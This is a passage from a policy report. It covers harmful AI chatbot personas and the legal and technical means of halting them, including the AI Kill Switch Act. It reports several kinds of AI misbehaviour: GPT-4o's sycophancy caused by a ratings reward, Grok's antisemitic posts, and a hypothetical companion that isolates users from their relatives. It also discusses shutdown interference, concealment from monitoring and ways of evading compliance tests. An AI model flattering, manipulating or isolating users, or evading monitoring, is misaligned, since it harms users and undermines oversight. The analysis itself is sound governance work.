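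OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, and mentions of the creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model then in use. But the habit had spread beyond the personality. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. Text written by the models, including mentions of goblins, had also gone into the training data for GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality but mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5's training had started before anyone found the cause. For Codex, its coding tool, the company relied instead on an instruction in the prompt and published a command that lets users remove it.

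The goblin tic was harmless, and one company's account of it can't show how often harmful traits spread this way. But the same mechanism could spread a harmful trait. If a developer had rewarded a companion for making users feel guilty about leaving, withdrawing that companion might not be enough. The developer would also need to test the default assistant and the next model for the same behaviour.

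### Four failures and how quickly the companies acted

Microsoft launched Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot, on Wednesday 23 March 2016. It soon posted racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. By then Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Averaged over a full day, that is about 4,000 tweets for each hour it stayed online. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a weakness in the chatbot. That Friday, its head of research, Peter Lee, apologised in a blog post (Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

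OpenAI took longer to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. As OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

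Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company relied on the users' reaction, which the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest was a poor guide.

OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about another 24 hours. Users therefore waited about three days for a partial correction and about five for a full one. The two steps worked well together because the edit was fast and the rollback removed the cause. Afterwards the company said it would add tests for sycophancy, treat personality problems as a reason to block a launch, and announce even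 subtle updates.

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, failed twice that year on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed its system prompt to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. For a few hours Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even when a baseball podcast had asked about a player's statistics (404 Media, *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, 2025). xAI called the change unauthorised and reversed it (The Decoder, 2025). The company did not say who was responsible, but said the change had bypassed its usual code review (Neowin, 2025). It promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten the review process and monitor the chatbot around the clock, according to the journalist Gonzales.

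Less than eight weeks later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted at length in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced this to a software update at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, which had added a set of discarded instructions to those that Grok received. By removing parts of the instructions and testing again, staff identified three lines as the main cause, one of which told Grok to reply "just like a human". They had noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, but xAI didn't disable Grok's replies on X until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later and 16 hours after the update. The faulty instructions had come in through other code, so a stricter review of prompt edits might not have caught them.

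Outsiders had reason to doubt that this was the whole explanation. Public logs show that xAI also removed a different line that night, one it had added two days earlier telling Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims (The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue*). On 12 July, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (Maginative (2025)). The computer scientist Talia Ringer had already said that a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" (Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*). If Musk and Ringer were right, deleting the instructions left part of the cause in place.

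The "MechaHitler" name also survived outside the company. xAI released a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the previous day's posts and sometimes gave that name as its own. Willison (2025) records that xAI edited the prompt again, telling the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. News coverage leaves a public description of a persona that any later model with a search tool can read.

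The suspension in July covered only Grok's account on X, and people could still chat with it privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. That was reasonable if the fault was in the code for replies on X, but not if it was in the model. A narrow restriction was harder to defend in January 2026, after people had used Grok to make undressed images of women and children. xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still offered it free (Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026)).

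In all four persona failures, the company itself decided to act. Three ended within about a day, but ChatGPT's took longer. Visibility probably explains much of the difference. Tay and Grok posted in public, where anyone could object. In July, X removed some of Grok's posts after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights group, according to a report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1146*. ChatGPT flattered people one at a time, in private, and many of them enjoyed it. Wren's conversations with Dana are much more like ChatGPT's. All four are famous cases in which the company acted, so they can't show what usually happens.

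### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez's study of that database is the best available evidence on what usually happens. The database collects public reports of harm, or near harm, involving AI. Two models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded the 1,400 incidents without access to the other's answers. Perez settled the hard disagreements by personal judgement and the rest by rules fixed in advance. Perez also dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental, leaving 1,213.

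| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from an agency or the executive | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |

Built-in switches were the rarest kind of stop, at 32 of 241. In most of the others, a person or institution had to decide.

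In 340 of the 972 incidents with no stop, someone could have used an available stop but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible but not available. Perez classed 506 of these gaps as legal, because the technical means existed but nobody had the authority to use them or to make someone else use them. The remaining 126 were technical, because someone would first have had to build the means.

The finding that most incidents involved no stop is fairly robust. The two models agreed in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, and 82.6% of the 677 incidents they coded identically throughout had no stop. They agreed less often, in 60% of cases, on whether a stop had been feasible, which is only 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Confusion often arises when a company could have switched its system off but had no duty to, because a coder can reasonably call that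 stop either available or absent.

The split between legal and technical gaps is even less certain, because it depends heavily on one coding rule. The rule classes harm from AI-generated content that spreads through platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap. Both models cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases. Without those cases, 257 legal gaps remain against 126 technical ones, which lowers the legal share from 80% to 67%. If the 249 cases were instead counted as technical, on the argument that no software can reliably screen such content in advance, the legal share would fall to 41%. Perez reports a check that reverses only the 78 cases where the rule settled a disagreement, which leaves the legal share at 68% or more.

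The definition of a stop matters even more for personas. Perez does not count a later patch, or a withdrawal after the harm is complete. The study lists Tay as a private stop but both of Grok's failures as incidents with no stop, even though xAI reversed the May change and disabled Grok's replies on X in July. The July failure may be listed this way because the database's summary mentions deleted posts and new filters but not the suspension. So the 80% figure includes some systems that companies changed by editing a prompt or retraining a model, because the study was not designed to count such repairs.

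The database also includes only reported incidents. Half of them date from 2024 or later, and a public scandal is far more likely to appear than a companion that gradually isolates one user. The database would also miss a bad character that a company quietly withdrew before anyone noticed. These two omissions bias estimates of how often personas are switched off in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

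Perez gives no separate figures for personas. The closest is a breakdown of the gaps in cases of physical harm, of which 51 were technical and only 13 legal. Eighteen of the 51 involved chatbots and other conversational systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. That number is approximate because Perez identified the type of system from the incident titles, but it suggests that the gravest persona harms don't fit the general pattern. A company can always end a chat, so these cases presumably lacked a reliable way to recognise the danger while the person was still typing. A legal power to switch the persona off would not have provided that, though it might have protected later users.

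The study therefore cannot establish how often companies switch off harmful personas, or how often they should. Switching a persona off is sometimes the wrong remedy, as it would have been in Wren's case, where deleting one line was enough. The study does show that people who stopped a harmful AI system rarely relied on a switch inside it.

### A new name for the same behaviour

Suppose that after a run of complaints the platform withdraws Wren in its original form. The next morning a companion called Robin appears in the gallery, with a new portrait and Wren's old description, including the line about being suspicious. The platform tells Ruth that it has decommissioned Wren.

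It has retired only the name, because Robin has the character that Ruth complained about. The new name also leaves users worse off, because anyone who had heard about Wren's fault gets no warning about Robin, and a platform that reviews a character after five complaints in a month would start counting again from zero. Complaint records should therefore stay with the description and its later versions. If Robin also inherits Wren's notes and asks Dana how the divorce is going, Dana may feel that only the portrait has changed.

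The reviewer can settle the matter by rerunning the 50 test conversations with Robin. Wren discouraged contact with a relative in 18 of them, and the corrected version did so in two. A count of 17 for Robin would mean the harmful persona is still in service, while a count of two would mean the platform has dealt with the complaint, even if Robin keeps Wren's sense of humour. Even with no failures in 50 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 conversations without a failure.

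If a ban on similar characters applied to any general resemblance, the platform could fairly object that all its companions run on one model and resemble each other, so the ban would soon cover everything it offers. The objection is much weaker if the reviewer tests only for the fault that justified the removal. If every companion turns out to have that fault, the cause is probably in the trained character, and withdrawing Wren was the wrong remedy.

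Comparing the wording of the two descriptions is a poor substitute for a test, because a company can rephrase a harmful line without changing its effect, and the same line can affect models differently. After the July failure, xAI removed the permission to make "politically incorrect" claims from Grok 3's prompt, but Grok 4's prompt allowed such claims if they were well supported, according to The Decoder. The similar wording might suggest that the old persona had returned, but xAI had blamed other lines for the failure, and only tests could show whether this one did harm in the new model. A return can also be unintended, as when the goblins came back in OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

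A company can also do the reverse, keeping the name but replacing the behaviour. After the rollback in April 2025, ChatGPT's users still saw the name GPT-4o, but the version that had flattered them was gone. For someone harmed by that version, the rollback was a real removal. A platform that kept the name Wren but rewrote the whole description would also have removed the old persona, and it should tell the people who talk to Wren every night about the change.

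## Who can order a persona switched off, and how compliance is checked

Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI each decided for themselves when to withdraw or correct a harmful persona. Few AI laws give anyone else the power to make a company act if it refuses.

### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. Only seven contain a binding stop requirement, meaning a public power to order a halt, a private duty to carry one out, or a duty to build in the means of halting. The seven are the EU AI Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean acts, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. None fully specifies how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may return. Several large countries, including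 Australia, Canada, India and the UK, had no binding AI statute in July 2026.

Some of the seven have little to do with harm to users. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a business customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made. That duty does not cover a persona that abuses users but labels its output correctly.

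Perez's survey doesn't cover government measures against a single user, removals from app stores, or laws that are not specifically about AI. Some of those laws matter a good deal for personas. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority used privacy law to order the maker of Replika to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of the risks to children.

### Which powers persona harm would trigger

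The table applies the main powers to two companions. One gradually isolates its users, as Wren did, and the other encourages suicide.

| Power | Who can use it | Trigger | Isolation | Encouraging suicide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 79 | National market surveillance authority | The system presents a risk and breaks the act | Only if it amounts to banned manipulation | The same, but with a stronger case |
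| EU AI Act, article 82 | National market surveillance authority | A high-risk system obeys the act but still presents a risk | No | No |
| EU AI Act, article 93 | European Commission | The Commission considers the measure necessary for a general-purpose model | Unlikely | Possible, if the fault is in the model |
| China, article 24 | The provider, which must act | The provider discovers a major safety risk | Perhaps | Yes |
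| China, article 30 | Several regulators | The provider breaks the rules and won't correct the breach, or the case is serious | Yes | Yes |
| Korea, article 60 | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | No | Yes, if the danger is imminent |
| Vietnam, article 12 | State agencies | A serious incident | Doubtful | Probably |

Under article 79 of the EU AI Act, a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, evaluates an AI system that seems to threaten health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system does not comply with the act, the authority must require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the operator does too little, the authority can itself restrict or recall the system. A recall can include disabling a system already in use, so this power could apply to a chatbot.

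To use it against Wren, the authority would have to show a breach, probably of the ban on manipulation that Ruth could cite in a complaint. The reviewer's tests show that Wren tended to discourage contact with relatives, but they don't prove manipulation or significant harm. The authority would also have to decide whether the "system" is Wren alone or the whole platform. Recalling the whole platform would remove thousands of companions that nobody has complained about.

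Under Article 82, the authority can act without finding a breach, but only against high-risk systems. The article would apply to Maya, the persona that interviews job applicants. If Maya met every requirement and her sarcasm still lowered the scores of people who stammer, the authority could require the operator to remove the risk. The high-risk rules would have to be in force first, and the Commission has proposed postponing them.

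Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a large model on which many products run. It can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Of the EU powers, only this one is aimed directly at a trained character, such as the flattering version of GPT-4o. But withdrawing a model also removes every other product built on it, so the Commission would need a very serious case.

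China's 2026 Measures on human-like AI services describe persona harm more directly than the other laws do. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and offer continuing emotional interaction. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), article 8 bans pandering to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Ruth's complaint about Wren would fit this ban well. The article also bans psychological manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions.

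Article 24 requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk to limit or stop the service and keep the records. Article 25 requires app stores to check that companion apps have completed their safety assessments, and to refuse, flag, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. Regulators can summon the head of the company for a meeting. Under article 30, they can also issue a warning, order a correction by a deadline and require the company to suspend new registrations. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service. For a large company, that order is a bigger threat than the fine, which is at most 200,000 yuan (about $30,000, according to Latham & Watkins) even when someone's life or health has suffered.

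Tencent removed custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June 2026, before China's AI companion rules took effect on 15 July. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen then announced that they would do the same by that date (Stanciuc, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026)). ByteDance directed users to another of its apps, which is for AI characters (ABC News, *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026)). The rules therefore removed many personas, apparently without any regulator testing one. A broad ban backed by the power to close a service gives a company good reason to drop the whole feature, including harmless characters, instead of looking for the harmful ones.

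Korea's shutdown power, in its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, is the fastest on paper. The head of any central government agency can request an emergency shutdown "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. This would cover a companion that was urging people to kill themselves, but not one that was slowly cutting them off from their families. But the government can only recommend that companies build a shutdown function, and because any agency may request a shutdown, none is clearly responsible for doing it. Korea's newer AI act lets the science minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

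In Vietnam, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and state agencies can order a suspension or recall themselves. A death would probably count as a serious incident, but it is hard to say when Wren's treatment of Dana became one. A temporary provision is more useful here because it doesn't require an incident. Until March 2027, or September 2027 in health care, education and finance, the authority can suspend systems that were already running when the law took effect if it finds that they risk serious harm.

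Perez points out that only two triggers in the survey, this provision and Korea's emergency shutdown, depend on risk and leave the judgement to someone other than the regulated company. Elsewhere, either the authority must first find a breach or the company must decide that its own product is dangerous. A company is unlikely to decide this about a flattering persona, whose users may rarely complain.

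### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no federal law designed for stopping AI systems. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 were withdrawn in June 2026 after an export-control order over national security, not a finding about how the models treated users. Anthropic restored access in stages by 1 July, after training a classifier to block the way around its safeguards that the government had cited.

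The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which U.S. Representative Ted Lieu introduced in July, would create a dedicated shutdown power. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power. These companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. A supporter quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argues that no current law guarantees that companies can do this when a system causes serious harm.

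The Secretary of Homeland Security could order proportionate action after a "covered incident". These incidents are interference with a shutdown, concealment from monitoring, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Most persona harm, including an AI companion's part in one teenager's suicide, would fall far short of those death and damage thresholds.

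The bill defines loss of control broadly, as the pursuit of a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended. A companion that began manipulating users into staying, against its company's wishes, might qualify. If the company had deliberately rewarded long conversations, it could argue that the goal was intended. On that reading, the government could stop accidental manipulation but not deliberate manipulation. That is a strange result for anyone concerned with personas, but it makes sense for a bill about systems escaping human control.

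The review timetable is short for the government and long for the courts.

| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| After the order | As soon as practicable, the company carries it out, preserves the model's weights and usage data, notifies users and confirms compliance. |
| Within 48 hours | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile. |
| Within five days of that request | The Secretary decides. Silence counts as a refusal. |
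| Within 60 days of the order | The company may petition the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

The company has 60 days to file, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to decide. It also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming service. Violating an order could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, so few companies would risk ignoring even a mistaken one.

### Orders to delete a model

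The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than halting the use of models and ordered companies to destroy them. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had trained a face-recognition model on users' photographs without proper consent. The FTC's 2021 order required it to delete the face data it had extracted without consent and any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with that data. If the order had covered only the photographs, Everalbum would have kept the product it had built from them.

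Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The 2024 order required it to delete the images it had collected for the system, along with any data, models or algorithms derived from them. It also barred the company for five years from using face recognition in its shops, pharmacies and online stores. The FTC's complaint alleged, among other things, that the system had wrongly flagged customers and that Rite Aid had taken too little care to prevent this.

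In both cases, the company had misused people's images and built the model from them. The harm a persona causes usually doesn't come from misused data. Wren discouraged contact with relatives because of a line its author wrote, and the developer of the model it ran on may have obtained all the training data lawfully. Deleting that model to remove one line would also destroy thousands of other personas.

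The data argument would be stronger against a company that had trained a companion on its users' intimate chats without permission. But the order would then depend on the missing consent, so the company would have to delete the model even if the character was kind and helpful. The same argument could not remove a cruel character trained on lawful data. Model deletion is therefore a poor remedy for persona harm in general, though a powerful one where the company has also broken privacy law.

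Rite Aid's five-year ban is a more promising precedent. The FTC could argue that continuing to offer a companion the company knows to be dangerous is an unfair practice, and seek a ban on that use. A company might, for example, have to stop offering romantic characters to minors but could keep the underlying model for other work. It is uncertain how far the FTC could take this, because Everalbum and Rite Aid both settled and no court ruled on the limits of the remedy.

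### Checking that the company complied

Both deletion orders relied on the company's own statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed everything required. The threat of prosecution deters false statements, especially when several employees know the truth. It is less useful when the signer doesn't know about a copy in a backup or on a contractor's server.

An employee who finds such a copy may be the best source of evidence. California and Connecticut protect safety staff at the largest AI developers, but only when they report dangers arising from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who discovered that a companion company had kept a character it claimed to have deleted would probably have to rely on general whistleblower law.

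The AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to verify a company's confirmation that it had carried out an order, through an audit, usage data, a site visit or other forensic work. Inspectors could compare the list of stored models with the computing bills, since a company still running a withdrawn model has to pay for the processors. A copy that nobody is running would leave much less evidence.

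Behavioural tests can show whether users still encounter the harmful behaviour, but not whether the company has kept the old version. For most persona complaints, the behaviour matters more. An authority should make the company preserve the old version for comparison until testing ends.

Compliance can be tested every month at low cost. Suppose an outside monitor holds 20 conversations a month with the corrected Wren and raises an alarm if Wren discourages contact with a relative in four or more. The original Wren did so 36% of the time and the corrected version 4%. The alarm would sound in about 96% of months if the original fault returned in full, and in fewer than 1% if the correction held. A partial return would be much harder to detect. At a failure rate of 10%, the alarm would sound in only about 13% of months, so the monitor should also add up the results over a longer period.

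The monitor should use ordinary customer accounts and vary the wording of its test messages, because a company that could recognise an inspector's account could switch the persona off for that account alone. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to run cleanly during official emissions tests but not on the road.

A company can also obey the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. In a dispute with the game company Epic, a US court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on purchases made through them and showed customers a warning screen, which the judge found was designed to put them off. The judge held Apple in contempt. An order about Wren should therefore specify the result the platform has to achieve. If it only required deleting the line "suspicious of anyone who upsets you",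 the platform could replace it with "wary of anyone who upsets you".

Someone has to keep checking that companies comply. US courts have supervised companies, including Microsoft, for years after competition cases, but a court that issues a single deletion order may lack the access and expertise to check that it was carried out. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing independent evaluators inside leading AI companies, with the access of an employee and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. But the arrangement would depend on contracts, and it is meant to pace the development of powerful models, so the evaluators may never look at AI companions.

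In a trial from 2027 to 2030, Connecticut can approve up to five independent organisations to verify that AI models meet standards for reducing risk. Developers can choose whether to take part. The results can serve as evidence in some private injury suits but not in the state's own enforcement, so the state couldn't use a failed check to support an order against a developer.

### Returning to service after a repair

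Aviation has a better-developed procedure for what happens after a halt. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019. China grounded the model on 11 March 2019, and Europe's regulator followed a day later. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was the last major regulator to ground it, on 13 March. It acted on preliminary evidence, before anyone had established the cause. Aircraft already in the air could finish their flights.

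The problem involved flight-control software and how it worked with a sensor, the pilots and the certification process, so replacing a part would not have solved it. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, 20 months after imposing it. By then it had specified the corrections, which every aircraft had to have "before further flight". Airlines had to prove that the repair had removed the risk. The FAA had set no date for the return and did not require the accident investigation to end first.

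An authority could treat a persona the same way. An order halting Wren would name the fault, the test Wren must pass and the outside body that runs it. Wren could return as soon as it passed, even if nobody knew why the word "suspicious" led the model to criticise sisters. Requiring no failures would be too strict, because even the corrected version occasionally discouraged contact, which can be good advice. A fairer standard would require Wren to do no worse than the same character without the harmful line.

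Wren differs from an aircraft in that the platform may move it to a new model within months, which may change its behaviour. Its certificate should therefore lapse when the model changes, until someone repeats the test.

Some faults can be repaired without a shutdown. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. Tesla sent out new software that added warnings and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. Two months earlier, California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars after one of its driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian. The choice between fixing a persona and suspending it would similarly depend on whether a reliable fix is ready and how much harm the persona could do before the company installs it.

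### Evidence and time limits for an emergency halt

An authority that waits for proof before halting a persona may act only after several people have died, but acting on the first allegation will sometimes halt a harmless one. The right standard of evidence depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Let *h* be the harm from leaving a dangerous persona running, *c* the harm from wrongly halting a safe one, and *p* the probability that the persona in question is dangerous. Halting it does less harm on average than leaving it running when *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *h*).

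Suppose a companion is reported to have told a user how to kill himself. Suppose also that three more days of service would do 20 times as much harm if the fault is real as a three-day pause would do if it isn't. The authority should then order the pause if the chance of a real fault is above about 5%. A single transcript that matches the platform's logs could be enough evidence.

Permanent removal needs much better evidence, because by then the company could repair the persona rather than leave it as it is. If wrongly removing the persona forever would do twice as much harm as keeping a badly repaired one, the threshold rises to about 67%. Nobody can measure *h* and *c* precisely, but the comparison shows why the two decisions need different standards of proof.

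The length of the halt should depend on how long it takes to learn more. A team can run 50 test conversations within a day, so a first order based on a credible report might last 72 hours. Extending it to 30 days should require test results, and any longer extension should require a hearing. Perez's recommendations for emergency orders to cloud providers and similar companies would also suit personas. Each order should give reasons, limit disruption to other users and expire soon unless the authority shows a fresh need. It should also say what must happen before service resumes and who decides whether it has happened.

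A court may block an order that covers too much. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the government had assumed that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A halt on all AI companions after one suicide would be open to the same criticism.

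The drilling companies gained little from their court victory. The government withdrew the blocked order and issued another with the same effect. An appeals court held that this was not contempt, because the judge had blocked only the first order. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. A small AI companion company could also fail during a long halt, and a persona might then never return, even if the order was a mistake.

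The AI Kill Switch Act would let only the company contest an order, which is too narrow for personas. Wren may earn the platform very little, so the platform might drop Wren to avoid paying lawyers. Wren's author and regular users should also be able to object, and Ruth should be able to object if the authority refuses to act or lifts the halt too early. When there is a credible risk to someone's life, the halt should continue while the authority hears the objections. In other cases, a reviewer could let the persona run in a restricted form.

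### Free-speech objections

Personas mostly produce words, so an order to switch one off is partly an order about speech. In Megan Garcia's lawsuit, Character.AI argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects its chatbots' output and its users' right to receive it. In May 2025 the judge declined to treat the output as speech at that early stage, which leaves the question open. Garcia's suit also sought damages for past harm, whereas an order that silences a persona in advance looks more like a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow.

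The Chinese Measures are a good reason to take the objection seriously. Article 8 forbids companions to foster dependence, but also to produce content that promotes "historical nihilism" or goes against socialist core values. Under article 30, regulators can close a service for breaking either rule. Many people in China suspect that the Measures are partly meant to raise the birth rate, according to ABC News. Whether or not they are right, a regulator with such broad grounds for closing a service can easily hide its real reason.

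Governments could reduce this danger by basing orders on a persona's tested effect on users, not on the opinions it expresses. An authority could require Wren to stop turning people against their relatives without considering its politics. This does not fully answer the objection, because advice to avoid your sister is also speech. But a court could check the evidence of the effect, and officials would find it harder to remove a persona merely for being offensive.

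Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025 is a harder case because the fault was the opinions themselves. A US government order to disable Grok over those opinions would probably have failed in court. German authorities would have had stronger grounds because they can prosecute some Nazi propaganda as a crime. xAI was free to disable the replies itself, since the First Amendment restrains the government, not private companies.

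## Who loses when a persona is switched off

Withdrawing Wren might protect Dana, but about 5,000 people talk to Wren and most have never complained. Some may rely on it to get through bad nights. The best evidence on what such users lose comes from changes to two companion apps in 2023 and from OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, first in 2025 and finally in 2026.

### Replika and Soulmate

When Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika on 3 February 2023, the company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that had flirted back the day before now replied "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

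De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied how attached users were to Replika and how the update affected them. In a survey of 101 users recruited through Reddit, people rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than the one with a close friend, but less so than the one with a close relative. In a second survey, another 120 users imagined losing various things forever and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. They gave Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. They expected to be no more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing a favourite app, which suggests that the mourning ratings did not simply measure disappointment. But these were devoted users predicting their own feelings, and Replika's chief executive helped to circulate the second survey.

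The researchers also analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. People were posting about four times as much overall, so the share of negative posts is a better measure. It rose by 11 percentage points and stayed high for nearly a month. There was no similar rise in the same period of 2022 or after another Replika update in June 2023. This is good evidence that the change itself upset the community. However, software classified the posts by tone, so the analysis doesn't measure how many people became ill.

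Soulmate, another companion app, closed at the end of September 2023 after giving users about a week's notice, according to Al-Sibai's *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*. For *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), Jaime Banks asked 58 users open-ended questions in the days before and after the closure. Most described the loss as a death, metaphorical or literal. Most also coped by saving the companion's persona to recreate it on another platform, and users often worked out with the companion how to handle the ending. Syracuse University, where Banks works, reports that a few users were merely disappointed and others were deeply distraught. Banks worries that people may grieve without support when nobody recognises their loss.

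*Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes a study of 30 disruptions across several companion platforms, in which Reddit users expressed more anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal feeling immediately afterwards. Several of these reactions were worse where users had less support with the transition.

### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. After protests under the hashtag #keep4o, the company restored the model for paying users within days. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February.

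*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described practical dependence, such as using it as a partner in a creative business. Some users had named their companion and thought it could not survive on another model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Comments collected in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) also include both emotional and practical complaints. One Japanese user had cried all morning, while an English-speaking user found the new model struggled with reasoning.

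For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Among posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or the relationship and 28% mentioned the lack of an equivalent replacement. Among posts that made a demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain or answer for its decisions, 42% wanted access to the model, 12% wanted a fairer transition and only 1% wanted compensation or similar redress. A language model coded the posts, and Wu has so far tested its reliability only for the reasons, on 200 posts.

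The posts came from 6,270 accounts, about one for every 80,000 people who used ChatGPT each week in spring 2025. Campaigners are not a random sample of users, so the posts can't show whether everyone else was indifferent or grieving in private.

OpenAI had already withdrawn one version of GPT-4o because it flattered users, and flattery tends to increase trust. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its removal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. So although users' protests are good evidence of what they would lose, they do little to show that a persona is safe.

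### The argument for continuity

Could these users be entitled to keep the persona? An argument that they are might run as follows:

1. The company invited users to become attached to the persona.
2. Users reasonably relied on the persona continuing.
3. The company could foresee that removing it would hurt them.
4. A company that invites reliance, and can foresee the harm of ending it, must continue.

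Replika's maker clearly invited attachment. It advertised "The AI companion who cares" and charged users to make the companion a partner or spouse. The invitation is less obvious with ChatGPT, which OpenAI offered as a general assistant. In Wren's case, a user wrote the character, but the platform built the memory that lets Wren ask about Dana's divorce.

Sometimes it is wrong for a company to invite users' attachment at all. If it trained a companion to make users feel guilty about leaving, the users' attachment is partly an injury, and the company can't repair that injury by continuing to cause it. These users may have a stronger claim than others to compensation or help, but a weaker claim to have the persona continue unchanged.

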